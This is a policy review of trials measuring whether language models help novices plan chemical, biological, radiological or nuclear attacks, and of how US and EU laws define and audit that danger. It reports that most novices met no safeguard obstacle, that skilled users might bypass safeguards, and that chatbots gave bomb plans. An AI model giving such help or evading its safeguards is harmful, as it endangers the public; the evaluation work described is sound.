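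Finally, the researchers calculate how easily chance could explain the gap between the groups. A p-value of 0.05 means that if the model made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least this large one time in twenty. By convention, researchers call a result statistically significant if its p-value is below 0.05. A higher p-value doesn't prove that the model is harmless, because a study with few participants can miss even a large effect.

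### The first studies

In 2023 a course at MIT gave students without a science background an hour to find out whether chatbots could help a non-expert cause a pandemic. The chatbots suggested four candidate pathogens, outlined how someone might make them and pointed to detailed protocols. Soice, Rocha and colleagues (2023) concluded in *Can large language models democratize access to dual-use biotechnology?* that chatbots would make pathogens capable of causing a pandemic widely accessible as soon as scientists credibly identified them. But the exercise only tested what the chatbots would tell the students. It had no control group, so we can't tell how much the students would have found in an hour with a search engine.

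In *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, a RAND study, Mouton, Lucas and Guest (2024) added a control group. Twelve teams of three researchers played attackers, with three teams in each of four scenarios. In each scenario, one team had only the internet, and the other two also had one of two language models. Each person could work up to 80 hours over seven weeks. The teams weren't quite novices, since the suggested line-up for each included someone with relevant biology experience.

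Experts in biology and security scored each plan from 1 to 9, and the researchers combined the two scores into one for viability:

viability = √(biology score × operations score)

This formula penalises a plan that is good in only one respect. One team scored 1.25 for biology and 4.50 for operations, which gave it a viability score of 2.37. An ordinary average would have been 2.88.

Teams with a model averaged 3.30 for viability, compared with 3.52 for teams without one. The p-value was 0.64, so chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about two times in three. None of the plans could have served as the basis for an effective attack. However, with only four teams in the control group, the study could have detected only a very large effect. It also tested the models with their safeguards on, and one model refused so many detailed questions that its users often went back to the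 internet.

The results of three extra teams, which brought the total to 15, suggest that the people mattered more than the model. Two of these teams knew little about biology or language models and came last and third from last, even though they had a model. The third, a team of language-model specialists, came first with 5.24, but Mouton and colleagues attribute its biology score to careful reading of scientific papers. The graders also scored its plan without the formal discussion that lowered the other teams' scores by more than half a point on average. A similar reduction would have put it behind the next-best team, which scored 5.11.

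OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) describes a study of 50 biology experts and 50 students. Half of each group could use GPT-4 and the internet, and the other half only the internet. They worked alone on five written tasks, one for each stage of creating a biological threat, and the graders didn't know who had used the model. Average accuracy was higher with GPT-4, by 0.88 points out of 10 for the experts and 0.25 for the students. Neither gain was statistically significant, and OpenAI called the uplift mild at most.

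The experts seem to have gained more than the students, but OpenAI had given the experts a research version of GPT-4 that answered dangerous questions without refusing. The gap between the two groups could therefore come from the experts' knowledge, the missing safeguards or chance. OpenAI also noticed a problem with scoring answers for completeness. Language models write at length, while someone using a search engine may find a detail and not write it down. The company admitted that it didn't know how large a gain would have to be to matter, a question Amazon's researchers later tried to settle in advance.

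### Novices in a laboratory

These early studies tested planning but not manual laboratory work. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) describes a small trial of that work at Los Alamos, the nuclear weapons laboratory, which also does biological research. The researchers asked ten employees with no laboratory experience to make bacteria produce a harmless protein, which takes about three days. Five had only the internet, and five also had OpenAI's o1 model.

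Three of the five with the model finished at the first attempt, compared with one of the five without it. If the model made no difference, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large in its favour about a quarter of the time. After a second attempt, four of those with the model had finished. The control group's total is unclear, because the paper reports one more success, which would make two, but gives the total as three. The laboratory's experts also helped anyone who got stuck, so the control group had some of the guidance that a chatbot is supposed to replace.

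The researchers' observations were more useful than the trial's statistical results. In early sessions, a version of ChatGPT that could handle video and sound repeatedly told participants to press a red button on equipment that had none. Users of o1 didn't have that problem, but some complained that its long answers slowed them down. Romero-Severson and colleagues think uplift studies should focus more on how people use a model and less on statistical significance. That is reasonable for improving safeguards, but a company deciding whether to release a model also needs to know how large the effect is.

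The largest laboratory trial took place in Massachusetts between June and August 2025. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, for 39 four-hour sessions. Participants worked alone on five tasks that together resemble the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless virus as a stand-in. They received safety training but no other laboratory instruction. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to a group that could use the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without safety classifiers. The other 76 had the internet but no AI. The staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group each sample came from.

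Only 4 of the 77 people with models completed the three core tasks (5.2 per cent), compared with 5 of the 76 without (6.6 per cent; p = 0.759). Because so few people finished, the result is very uncertain. It is compatible with anything from the models cutting the success rate by about three-quarters to their multiplying it by 2.6. The researchers had planned the trial assuming success rates of about 19 per cent without the models and 40 per cent with them. At the rates they saw, the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

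Some other results suggest that the models helped a little. In growing cells, one of the core tasks, 69 per cent of the model group succeeded, compared with 55 per cent of the control group, a difference that just missed statistical significance. People with models also tended to get further through each procedure before they failed. Combining the data from all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that a model makes success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the main result.

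The participants' opinions were less favourable. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because laboratory technique is easier to show than to describe. Between the second and eighth weeks, people with models grew less convinced that the models were helping, while people without them grew more convinced that a model would have helped. Those who used the models most did no better at growing cells than those who used them least.

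A reanalysis published in November 2026 found that bad advice, as well as a lack of tacit knowledge, held the novices back. Their failure therefore does not show that a lack of tacit knowledge would stop terrorists. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, by Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, describes how researchers from SecureBio and RAND examined the participants' laboratory notebooks and conversations with the models. They concentrated on a task that began with choosing the right pieces of DNA and a method for joining them, which takes no manual skill.

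The original analysis counted 56 of the 60 model users who ordered materials as having ordered the right ones. But many ordered several pieces and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 people used a combination and method that could have worked, and 12 of them (41 per cent) succeeded. If all 60 had started correctly and succeeded at the same rate, about 25 would have succeeded, twice as many. That estimate is probably too high, because people who chose correctly may also have been more careful in the lab.

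According to Rodriguez and colleagues, models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes and handle badly written questions better. The trial is therefore weaker evidence about current models than about those of mid-2025. It still isn't clear how much the better advice would help, since nobody has watched the same novices follow it.

Jia, Bostock and Mak argue in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* that the simplest route to biological misuse needs only basic laboratory skills. The trial gives their argument some support, because more than half of the control group learned to grow cells without a teacher or a chatbot, more than the researchers had expected. But about 94 per cent of all participants failed to complete the core sequence in eight weeks, even though they were given an equipped laboratory and didn't have to obtain restricted materials or link the tasks into one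 continuous process.

### Novices at a computer

Studies of written biology problems have found much larger effects. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, a study by Scale AI and SecureBio, 57 novices worked on eight sets of problems, some for as long as 13 hours. Those with AI could use several 2025 models, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4, and compare their answers. Access raised accuracy from about 5 per cent to over 17 per cent.

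The study describes the novices with models as 4.16 times more accurate, but 4.16 is a ratio of odds. The odds of a correct answer are the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong:

- **Without models:** 0.05 ÷ 0.95 = 0.053
- **With models:** 0.053 × 4.16 = 0.22, which corresponds to an accuracy of about 18 per cent

Novices with models were therefore about three and a half times as likely to answer correctly, but they still got more than four out of five answers wrong.

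The novices also beat experts on three of the four benchmarks that allowed a comparison. On a test of virology troubleshooting, they scored 27.7 per cent and the experts 22.2 per cent. The comparison is not entirely fair, because the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, while the novices had ample time. Only ten people, all from non-scientific backgrounds, answered the written and multiple-choice questions, so much of the evidence depends on how typical those ten were.

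In one exercise, everyone received the scientific paper on which the task was based, and having a model made no clear difference. People with models scored 53 per cent, against 58 per cent for those without. This may mean that much of a model's usefulness lies in finding the right source. The comparison has problems, though, because the researchers accidentally left out part of the instructions and the models sometimes refused.

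On most of the benchmarks, the best model working alone beat the novices who used models. Novices may therefore gain more as they learn when to trust the answers. The study also reports that 89.6 per cent of participants with models gave no indication of difficulty getting past safeguards. That is worrying, though some of them may have had difficulty without mentioning it.

The gap between these results and the laboratory trial's isn't very surprising. In a written test, the model can produce the whole answer for the novice to copy, but in a laboratory the novice still has to carry out the experiment. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, a September 2026 review, describes the evidence on laboratory tasks as mixed and still counts experimental skill as a significant barrier for non-experts.

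### What companies have found in their own trials

Developers' own trials have mostly been small. Gupta and colleagues list several by Anthropic. In 2024, a trial with 30 experts found no significant uplift from Claude 3, and a later laboratory exercise with eight people found no evidence of uplift. In 2025, Anthropic compared groups of eight to ten people on planning tasks and reported an uplift of 2.53 times with Claude Opus 4 and 1.70 times with Claude Sonnet 4. These results fit its decision to release only Opus 4 under the stronger ASL-3 protections. With groups that small, one or two unusually able people could change the ratio a good deal.

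Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a November 2026 planning exercise that compared two open-weight models. Ten people used Beam, Reflection's first open-weight model, and ten used Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot. Nine of the ten people with Beam scored zero, as did eight of the ten with Kimi K3. The difference wasn't statistically significant.

Because every participant had a model, the trial could not measure how much either model adds to a search engine. The design fits Reflection AI's policy of judging whether a release adds risk beyond what comparable open-weight models already create. OpenAI instead compares its models with the tools available in 2021. The scores are also a sign that the exercise was too hard. When 17 out of 20 people score zero, a trial is unlikely to detect a moderate difference between the models.

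### Amazon's study of all four kinds of weapon

The study by Gupta and colleagues is the main exception to the focus on biology. According to the text, Amazon and Nemesys Insights invited more than 7,000 people and ended up with 527 usable participants, but the group sizes in the results table add up to 531. The paper doesn't explain the difference. Four people wouldn't change the findings much, but a reader can't tell which total the calculations are based on.

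Participants in the chemical, biological and radiological scenarios needed at least one relevant college course but couldn't have a degree in the field. The researchers excluded complete beginners because they thought beginners couldn't act on a model's guidance, and excluded trained people because they might not need it. Each participant played a lone attacker with $7,500 who wanted to harm at least a hundred people at a public event. The researchers chose the weapon and the target, so the study didn't test whether a model helps someone choose them.

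The participants in each domain formed three groups:

- Group A wrote a plan without the model on the first day and revised it with the model on the second.
- Group B wrote a plan without the model and then stopped.
- Group C wrote a plan with the model from the start.

The researchers could then measure two kinds of uplift. Generative uplift is the model's help in writing a plan from scratch, which they measured by comparing Group C's plans with the first-day plans of Groups A and B. Revisionist uplift is its help in improving an existing plan, which they measured by comparing Group A's second-day plans with its first-day ones.

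The second comparison can't separate the model's help from the effect of extra time. Group A got four more hours on the second day, and most people can improve a plan in four hours with or without AI. Group B didn't come back to revise its plans with a search engine, so the comparison is biased toward finding revisionist uplift.

Sixty-seven experts graded the plans, some on the science and others on practical matters such as avoiding the police. To keep the grading blind, the organisers removed phrases that would have revealed who had used the model, but the graders may still have guessed sometimes. In the Scale AI and SecureBio study, answers from people with models were about 38 words longer on average and contained more step-by-step lists.

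#### The rule for material uplift

Gupta and colleagues decided in advance what would count as material uplift. On at least one measure, the gain had to be statistically significant at the 5 per cent level after adjusting for the number of comparisons. Without this adjustment, a study that makes dozens of comparisons will usually find a few "significant" results by luck. The gain also had to be at least 10 per cent of the measure's full range. Both conditions had to hold for generative and for revisionist uplift.

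On a 100-point scale, 10 per cent of the range is 10 points, whatever the starting score. An increase from 40 to 49 would be too small, even if it were statistically significant. An increase from 40 to 52 would be large enough, but would count only if it were statistically significant.

The size requirement prevents a trivial improvement from counting as dangerous just because the study was large. It works less well for rare disasters. If a model raised the estimated chance of a mass-casualty attack from 2 to 11 per cent, the risk would be more than five times as high, but the increase of 9 points would be too small to count. A rule that also considered the ratio of the two figures would catch such cases.

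#### The results

Experts also rated the quality of the model's instruction, and the researchers compared the estimated chance of delivering each weapon with the record of past plots:

| Domain | Model-assisted plans rated expert-level or better for instruction | Material uplift | Estimated chance of delivery with the model | Share of past plots that got that far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | 69% | No | 11% | 55% |
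| Biological | 19% | No | 7% | 26% |
| Radiological | 68% | Yes | 23% | 7% |
| Nuclear | 26% | No | 8% (material only) | 17% (material only) |

The chemical result illustrates why expert-sounding answers don't prove that a model makes novices more capable. The model's chemical instructions were rated as highly as its radiological ones, yet it didn't significantly improve the science in the participants' chemical plans. The participants may have been able to find equally good chemistry through a search engine, or may have failed to use the model's answers.

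The radiological benchmark in the last column is low because only 3 of 42 past plots led to the use of a weapon. An estimated 23 per cent chance of delivery is well above that benchmark but would have fallen short of the chemical and biological ones. The benchmarks were a separate test of whether the plans were reliable and weren't part of the rule for material uplift.

The published text also makes it hard to confirm that the radiological result met the whole rule. The results table marks it as material uplift, but the rule requires gains for both plans written from scratch and revised plans, and the text reports significant gains in the technical scores only for plans written from scratch. The technical experts gave those plans an average 28 per cent chance of delivery, and the revised plans 17 per cent. For the result to meet the size requirement on that measure, Group A's original plans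 must have averaged 7 per cent or less, but the paper doesn't give that average. The uplift may have been on another measure. There is fairly good evidence that the model helped novices write a radiological plan, but the evidence that it helped them improve one is harder to check.

Amazon treated the finding as real, which was sensible for a company deciding whether to release a model. The model passed a retest after Amazon's changes, but the paper doesn't give the scores, so outsiders can't tell how far below the thresholds it fell. The retest measured how well the safeguards hold up against ordinary novices, and someone skilled at bypassing them might still get the help the model originally gave.

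#### The nuclear scenario

The nuclear part of the study was about smuggling fissile material, not building a bomb. Participants played a black-market smuggler with $75,000 who wanted enough material for one weapon. They needed no scientific background, because Gupta and colleagues consider theft and smuggling the main nuclear risk from people without one. This choice is defensible because getting the material is the main obstacle to making a bomb.

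The study found no material uplift in this scenario, which is mildly reassuring about smuggling. It didn't test whether the model could help someone design a weapon, produce plutonium or enrich uranium, so it doesn't prove that chatbots can't help with nuclear weapons.

### From a plan to an attack

No uplift study can have its participants carry out an attack, so someone always has to judge whether a plan would work. In the Amazon study, experts estimated each plan's chance of success and often disagreed. The technical experts gave the biological plans an average 2.6 per cent chance of causing mass casualties, while the security experts gave the same plans about 20 per cent, perhaps because they overlooked scientific mistakes that a biologist would notice at once. The researchers used the lower figure, which seems reasonable, but the gap between the two groups is larger than most of the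 effects that uplift studies try to detect.

Mouton and colleagues found only 36 attacks with biological weapons among more than 209,000 terrorist attacks over 50 years, and at least half of the 36 killed nobody. This is strong evidence that such attacks have been difficult, but weaker evidence about the future, because those attackers didn't have a chatbot that could answer questions at every step.

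The effect of such an adviser depends on which steps it improves. Suppose an attack has seven steps, and each has a 70 per cent chance of success once the earlier ones have worked. The chance of completing all seven is:

0.7⁷ ≈ 8%

If a model raises the chance of success at one of the seven steps to 95 per cent, the overall chance rises only to about 11 per cent. If it raises all seven to 95, the overall chance is about 70 per cent. But if one step is obtaining fissile material, and the model can't improve the 1 per cent chance of doing so, the overall chance stays below 1 per cent even with the other six at 95. The numbers are invented, but they help explain why modest help throughout a biological project could be more dangerous than excellent help with one part of a nuclear project.

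Real attackers also differ from volunteers in ways that could make the studies too reassuring or too alarming. An attacker may have months to work, a strong motive and the chance to learn from failures, while the Amazon participants had a day or two and OpenAI's had five hours. But an attacker also has to buy equipment without attracting attention, work without a safety supervisor and keep going after an accident. Laboratory trials leave out most of these obstacles, and participants who only write a plan can address them in a sentence.

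Human trials, like content tests, often cover models that are out of date by the time the results are published. Hong and colleagues published their results six months after the last session. Developers release new models every few months, so they often have to decide whether to release a model using benchmarks of that model and human trials of an older one.

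## How do laws define the danger, and what audits do they require?

Laws that regulate this danger must define it in terms that a company's lawyers can apply. American and European rules differ on which developers they cover, what kind of help counts, how much harm it must threaten, and whether a company is responsible for information that anyone could have looked up. They also differ on who does the checking: California dropped a plan for compulsory independent audits, while the European Union's Code of Practice usually calls for outside evaluators.

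### Two early attempts

President Biden's Executive Order 14110, signed in October 2023, covered models that could pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. Its first example was a model that makes it substantially easier for non-experts to design, make, acquire or use a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapon. Coverage depended on a model's capabilities, so a model could be covered even if its developer had added safeguards.

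The order required companies to tell the government about any model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and to share the results of their red-team tests. It set a lower threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequences. It didn't specify a number of deaths or exempt public information, although a model that only repeated public information would hardly lower a barrier. President Trump rescinded the order on 20 January 2025. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes an apparent shift in federal policy since then, from the safety of AI systems to security against threats such as cyberattacks.

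California's legislature tried to go further in 2024 with a bill, SB 1047. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024) analyses a June draft, which defined "critical harm" to include the creation or use of a CBRN weapon "in a manner that results in mass casualties". The draft didn't specify how many casualties that meant. Cyberattacks and crimes committed by a model acting autonomously would have counted if they caused either mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage.

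The bill applied only to models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and $100 million of computing power to train. The June draft would have required developers to assess the risk before using or releasing a model, and barred them from releasing one that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. From 2028 they would also have needed a certificate from an accredited outside auditor. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the final bill that September. He objected that a law limited to the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller ones might be just as dangerous.

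### Expert-level assistance and fifty deaths

After the veto, Newsom convened a group of experts whose report became the basis for a much narrower bill, SB 53. He signed it in September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. Newsom had objected to the size limit in SB 1047, but the new law has one too. It applies to "frontier developers", which train models using more than 10²⁶ operations, and most of its duties apply only to those with annual revenues above $500 million. A small company with a very capable model therefore has fewer duties, and a developer that stays below the computing limit has none under this law, even if its model can provide detailed information about pathogens.

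SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a frontier model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model providing "expert-level assistance in the creation or release" of a CBRN weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's or user's control.

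In SB 53, "expert-level" describes the assistance, so the user could be a beginner or a trained chemist, whereas Executive Order 14110 was concerned with non-experts. An expert can judge whether assistance is expert-level by reading a chatbot's answers, but the definition of catastrophic risk also requires a material risk that the assistance will contribute to a disaster. In Amazon's study, for example, experts rated the instruction in most model-assisted chemical plans as expert-level or better, but the study found no material uplift. A company with similar results could reasonably say that its model gave expert-level assistance but did not pose a catastrophic risk as SB 53 defines it.

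The law sets a threshold for the size of the harm but not for its probability. Suppose a company estimates that its model creates a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of an attack that kills 10,000 people. The expected number of deaths is one a year, but an attack would far exceed the threshold of 50. The company is the first to judge whether a 1 in 10,000 chance is "material."

The casualty threshold is low for the field. Amazon's study included only scenarios aimed at a hundred or more casualties, and OpenAI's definition of severe harm refers to thousands of deaths or grave injuries. The alternative threshold of $1 billion in damage probably matters most for radiological weapons, which could contaminate an expensive part of a city without killing 50 people.

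"Creation or release" may not cover some of the help that auditors test for. The nuclear part of Amazon's study was about smuggling fissile material, and a company could argue that smuggling comes before creating a weapon and isn't part of it. Executive Order 14110, by contrast, explicitly mentioned acquisition. This part of the definition also excludes conventional explosives, so the bomb plans that GAO got from two chatbots in 2026 would not count as assistance with a CBRN weapon, even if the bomb could have killed more than 50 people.

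### When the information is already public

SB 53 excludes the risk posed by information a model produces if the public can already get that information "in a substantially similar form" from another source. That source can't be another foundation model, the law's term for a broadly trained, general-purpose model. The exclusion is easy to apply to some answers and very hard to apply to others.

Suppose a user asks how a nuclear weapon works, and the chatbot paraphrases an encyclopedia entry on fission. The exclusion applies because the entry is public, a person wrote it, and the chatbot's version has much the same content and form. This is true even if the user turns out to be a terrorist. The answer probably wouldn't have counted as expert-level assistance anyway, so the exclusion mainly saves the company from having to argue that it wasn't.

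Now suppose the user describes a goal and some equipment. The chatbot collects forty public claims from scientific papers, old manuals and online forums, discards the wrong ones, and arranges the rest into a plan that suits the equipment and that nobody has published.

The company could argue that the "information" consists of the forty facts, all of which the user could have looked up. On that reading, the exclusion would cover most of what a model learns from public text, and the law's CBRN provision would apply mainly to new discoveries and leaked secrets. The state could reply that the information is the plan, which isn't available anywhere in a similar form.

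The state's reading seems better. If it were enough for each fact to be public, the words about form would have little effect. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) also describes the exemption as covering information "in substantially the same form as a publicly available source", which suggests comparing the information with a single source. But the committee lists the exemption among the changes that narrowed the bill to meet opponents' concerns, so a court might interpret it broadly. The Energy Department's rules on classification by compilation deal with a similar problem.

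Some cases fall in between. A faithful translation of a public document is probably still in a substantially similar form. A summary that picks out the ten useful pages of a thousand-page report is harder to classify, because finding those pages may have been the difficult part.

The final version of SB 1047, by contrast, excluded harm from information that was "reasonably publicly accessible by an ordinary person" without the model. Under that wording, evidence that novices with a search engine couldn't assemble the plan would have counted directly against the company. The SB 53 test depends on the form of the information, so the same evidence is only indirectly relevant. An auditor applying SB 53 would do better to find the closest public source and ask experts what the chatbot's answer adds to it.

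The exclusion applies only if the information is available from a source other than a foundation model, so a company cannot rely on it just because a rival's chatbot gives the same answer. This is stricter than the frameworks of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which allow some consideration of what rivals already offer. The exclusion may become harder to apply as chatbots write more of the web, since an auditor who finds a matching page may not be able to tell whether a person wrote it.

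### Disclosure without an audit

SB 53 works mainly by making companies disclose what they do. A large frontier developer must:

- publish a framework that describes how it sets capability thresholds, assesses catastrophic risks, applies safeguards and uses third parties, and then comply with it;
- publish, by the time it releases a new frontier model, summaries of its risk assessments and their results, including how far outside evaluators were involved;
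- send the state's Office of Emergency Services a regular summary of any assessment of risks from using its models internally, normally every three months;
- report critical safety incidents within 15 days of discovering them, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

The law also protects employees who report serious dangers and prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Smaller frontier developers must also report incidents, but their public reports can be much more basic.

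An earlier version of the bill would have required independent audits from 2030. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, legislators removed that requirement to address opposition, and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. A company must still describe its approach to using third parties, but the law doesn't set a minimum amount of outside testing or give evaluators any particular access.

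ARI, an advocacy group that wants stronger federal rules, argues that California has no systematic way to check whether companies keep their commitments. The state would have to rely on press reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. ARI also points out that SB 53 sets no standard for the commitments themselves. A company could say it does almost nothing about these risks because it considers them unimportant, and it could drop a promise by publishing a new framework. If it found a serious catastrophic risk in a model already on the market, the law wouldn't require it to reduce that risk.

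This criticism is mostly right, but SB 53 gives published promises more force. Anthropic could once weaken its security standard a few days before a release without breaking any law. It can still change its framework, but it must now publish the new version and a justification within 30 days of a material change. If it doesn't do what it has published, the state can take it to court.

Secrecy limits what companies disclose about CBRN weapons. SB 53 lets companies redact their published documents to protect public safety, national security or trade secrets, but they must describe the redactions as far as they safely can and keep the unredacted information for five years. A company can therefore report that a model passed a biological test without publishing the questions, and SB 53 doesn't require it to show them to an outside expert either.

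The definition of an incident is also narrow, because weapons assistance counts as a catastrophic risk incident only if harm has already resulted. If a company discovers that its chatbot gave a stranger detailed help with a pathogen, and nobody has been hurt, it probably doesn't have to report this as a critical safety incident. Auditors would want to study such near misses because actual attacks are so rare. Starting in January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must publish an annual summary of reported incidents, with the companies' identities removed.

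### New York's law

The New York legislature passed its own law on advanced models, the RAISE Act, in June 2025. That version was stricter than SB 53. According to ARI, it would have required companies to maintain reasonable safeguards and avoid releasing models that posed unreasonable catastrophic risks. It defined the relevant harm as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage.

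Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December after legislators agreed to amend it. The amended act is much closer to California's. It applies mainly to frontier developers with more than $500 million in revenue, uses a similar definition of catastrophic risk, and relies on published frameworks instead of banning unreasonably risky releases. It still differs from California's law by giving companies 72 hours, not 15 days, to report a safety incident and by creating an office in New York's Department of Financial Services to oversee them. Penalties can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

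### Europe's Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act sets stricter duties for general-purpose models that pose a "systemic risk", and presumes that a model does so if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. California's limit is ten times higher, so a model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ operations would normally come under only the European rules. The Act defines systemic risk by a model's reach and its possible effects on health, safety, security and society, and sets no threshold for deaths or financial damage. Developers must evaluate models that pose such a risk, including by adversarial testing, and assess and reduce the risks.

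The Code of Practice, published in July 2025, explains how they can do this. Its safety and security chapter lists four risks that developers must always assess: CBRN weapons, loss of control, offensive hacking and harmful manipulation. The CBRN risk includes significantly lowering the barriers for malicious actors and significantly increasing their potential impact. It covers a weapon's design, development, acquisition, release, distribution and use, so help with smuggling fissile material would clearly count. The Code doesn't expressly exclude public information, but a developer could argue that its model doesn't lower a barrier if a search engine is just as helpful.

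The Code calls for state-of-the-art evaluations suited to each risk, so a simple refusal rate isn't enough. Its examples include question sets, benchmarks, red-teaming, human uplift studies and simulations. It also mentions proxy evaluations for classified materials, which are useful for nuclear weapons because the real questions may be secret. Testers must try hard to draw out what the model can do, including by using versions with few safeguards. The Code doesn't require every method for every model, so a company can choose a cheap benchmark over an expensive laboratory trial if it can justify the choice.

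Qualified independent evaluators must test the model, in addition to the developer's own staff. A developer doesn't need independent evaluators if it can show that the model is similarly safe to, or safer than, one that has already gone through the process, or if it searched early for suitable evaluators and found none. The second exception could matter a good deal for nuclear weapons, because few independent evaluators have both the expertise and permission to use it. Developers send their reports to the EU's AI Office, so a regulator sees much more than the public does.

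Signing the Code is voluntary, and Meta declined to sign when it was published. A company that doesn't sign must still comply with the Act and show how it does so. The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026, though models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission can demand information, evaluate a model itself or through independent experts, and restrict or withdraw the model. It can also fine a company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $50 billion in annual revenue, the maximum fine would be $1.5 billion, compared with California's maximum of $1 million per violation.

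The definitions compare as follows:

| Rule | Models or developers covered | Help that counts | Harm required | Public information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 (revoked) | Reporting above 10²⁶ operations | Substantially lowering barriers for non-experts | Serious risk, no figure | No express exclusion |
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | Above 10²⁶ operations and $100 million in training cost | Causing or enabling the creation or use of a CBRN weapon | Mass casualties, no figure | Excluded if an ordinary person could reasonably get it |
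| SB 53 | Above 10²⁶ operations, with most duties above $500 million in revenue | Expert-level assistance in creation or release | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage | Excluded if public in a substantially similar form |
| RAISE Act as amended | Close to SB 53 | Close to SB 53 | Close to SB 53 | Close to SB 53 |
| EU Act and Code | Presumption above 10²⁵ operations | Significantly lowering barriers or increasing impact | Systemic risk, no figure | No express exclusion |

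### The federal focus on hacking

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. Published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), it directs agencies to build a classified process for measuring the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models score high enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then choose to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The order expressly doesn't authorise a compulsory licence.

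The order never mentions chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A model that was outstanding at virology but mediocre at hacking wouldn't meet the definition, so this process would give the government no reason to ask for it. A model that is good at both might reach the government through the cyber test, but the order doesn't require anyone to examine its biological capabilities.

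The government still tests for weapons risks through the Center for AI Standards and Innovation's voluntary agreements with developers. The Congressional Research Service notes that the earlier agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI didn't provide for public transparency about the tests or include every frontier developer. It also warns that the new scheme could have gaps if major developers decline to take part or if agencies define the covered models too narrowly.

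Outsiders can't check how narrow the definition is. Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that officials had met their August deadline but wouldn't disclose what was in the framework, who had seen it or when companies would use it. It was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News (2026), and The Information reported in November that the administration was refusing to release information about it. The good reasons for keeping the test questions secret don't obviously apply to the rules for taking part. The unpublished framework may go beyond hacking, but the order that created it gives no reason to expect this.

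The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticises another part of the design, the NSA's dual role in setting the standard and deciding which models meet it. It proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, assess the models while cleared government officials keep the final decision. These centres already have secure facilities and don't depend on AI companies for money. The proposal is about hacking, but a similar arrangement could suit testing chatbots on nuclear weapons, where the main difficulty is finding independent people who may lawfully see the answers.

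The administration also acted outside the voluntary scheme in June 2026, when it required Anthropic to suspend access to a frontier model, but the concern was again the model's cyber capabilities. EU law therefore gives a developer the clearest legal reason to run a serious CBRN evaluation, even if the developer and most of its users are American. California law gives it a reason to publish a summary of whatever testing it does.

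### Proposals in Congress

Several members of Congress want compulsory checks. On the day GAO published its report on attack plans, Senator Hassan announced an "AI Safety Legislative Push", according to a press release carried by Targeted News Service. She will chair the Senate Homeland Security Committee from January 2027, and Mascaro reports that one of her first hearings will cover AI risks and ways to improve safety. In 2025 she and the Republican Jim Banks had proposed a smaller measure. Her office's *Senators Hassan, Banks Introduce Bipartisan Legislation to Increase AI Security* describes two federally funded research competitions, one to strengthen AI systems' defences and one to reveal how they make decisions.

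GAO's findings support testing whether chatbots help with ordinary terrorism more than they support any particular CBRN test, since its investigators didn't ask about CBRN weapons. If Congress responded to the report by copying California's definition, the new law wouldn't cover the bomb plot that prompted it.

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act in the House in July 2026. The Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* reports that the bill would require large frontier developers to undergo independent audits and publish transparency reports. A commentary on the bill, *Congress moves at tech pace*, adds that developers would have 72 hours to report incidents and that large developers would appear in a public register. The Government Accountability Office would report every year on whether the auditors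 were still independent of the companies they audit. That would address a weakness, because an auditor who relies on a few AI companies for business has a reason not to upset them.

Giella (2026) reports in *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan in Chuck Schumer Senate Majority Leader* that Senator Chris Van Hollen, who is running for majority leader, has also called for mandatory independent evaluation. His plan would make developers liable for the risks their products create.

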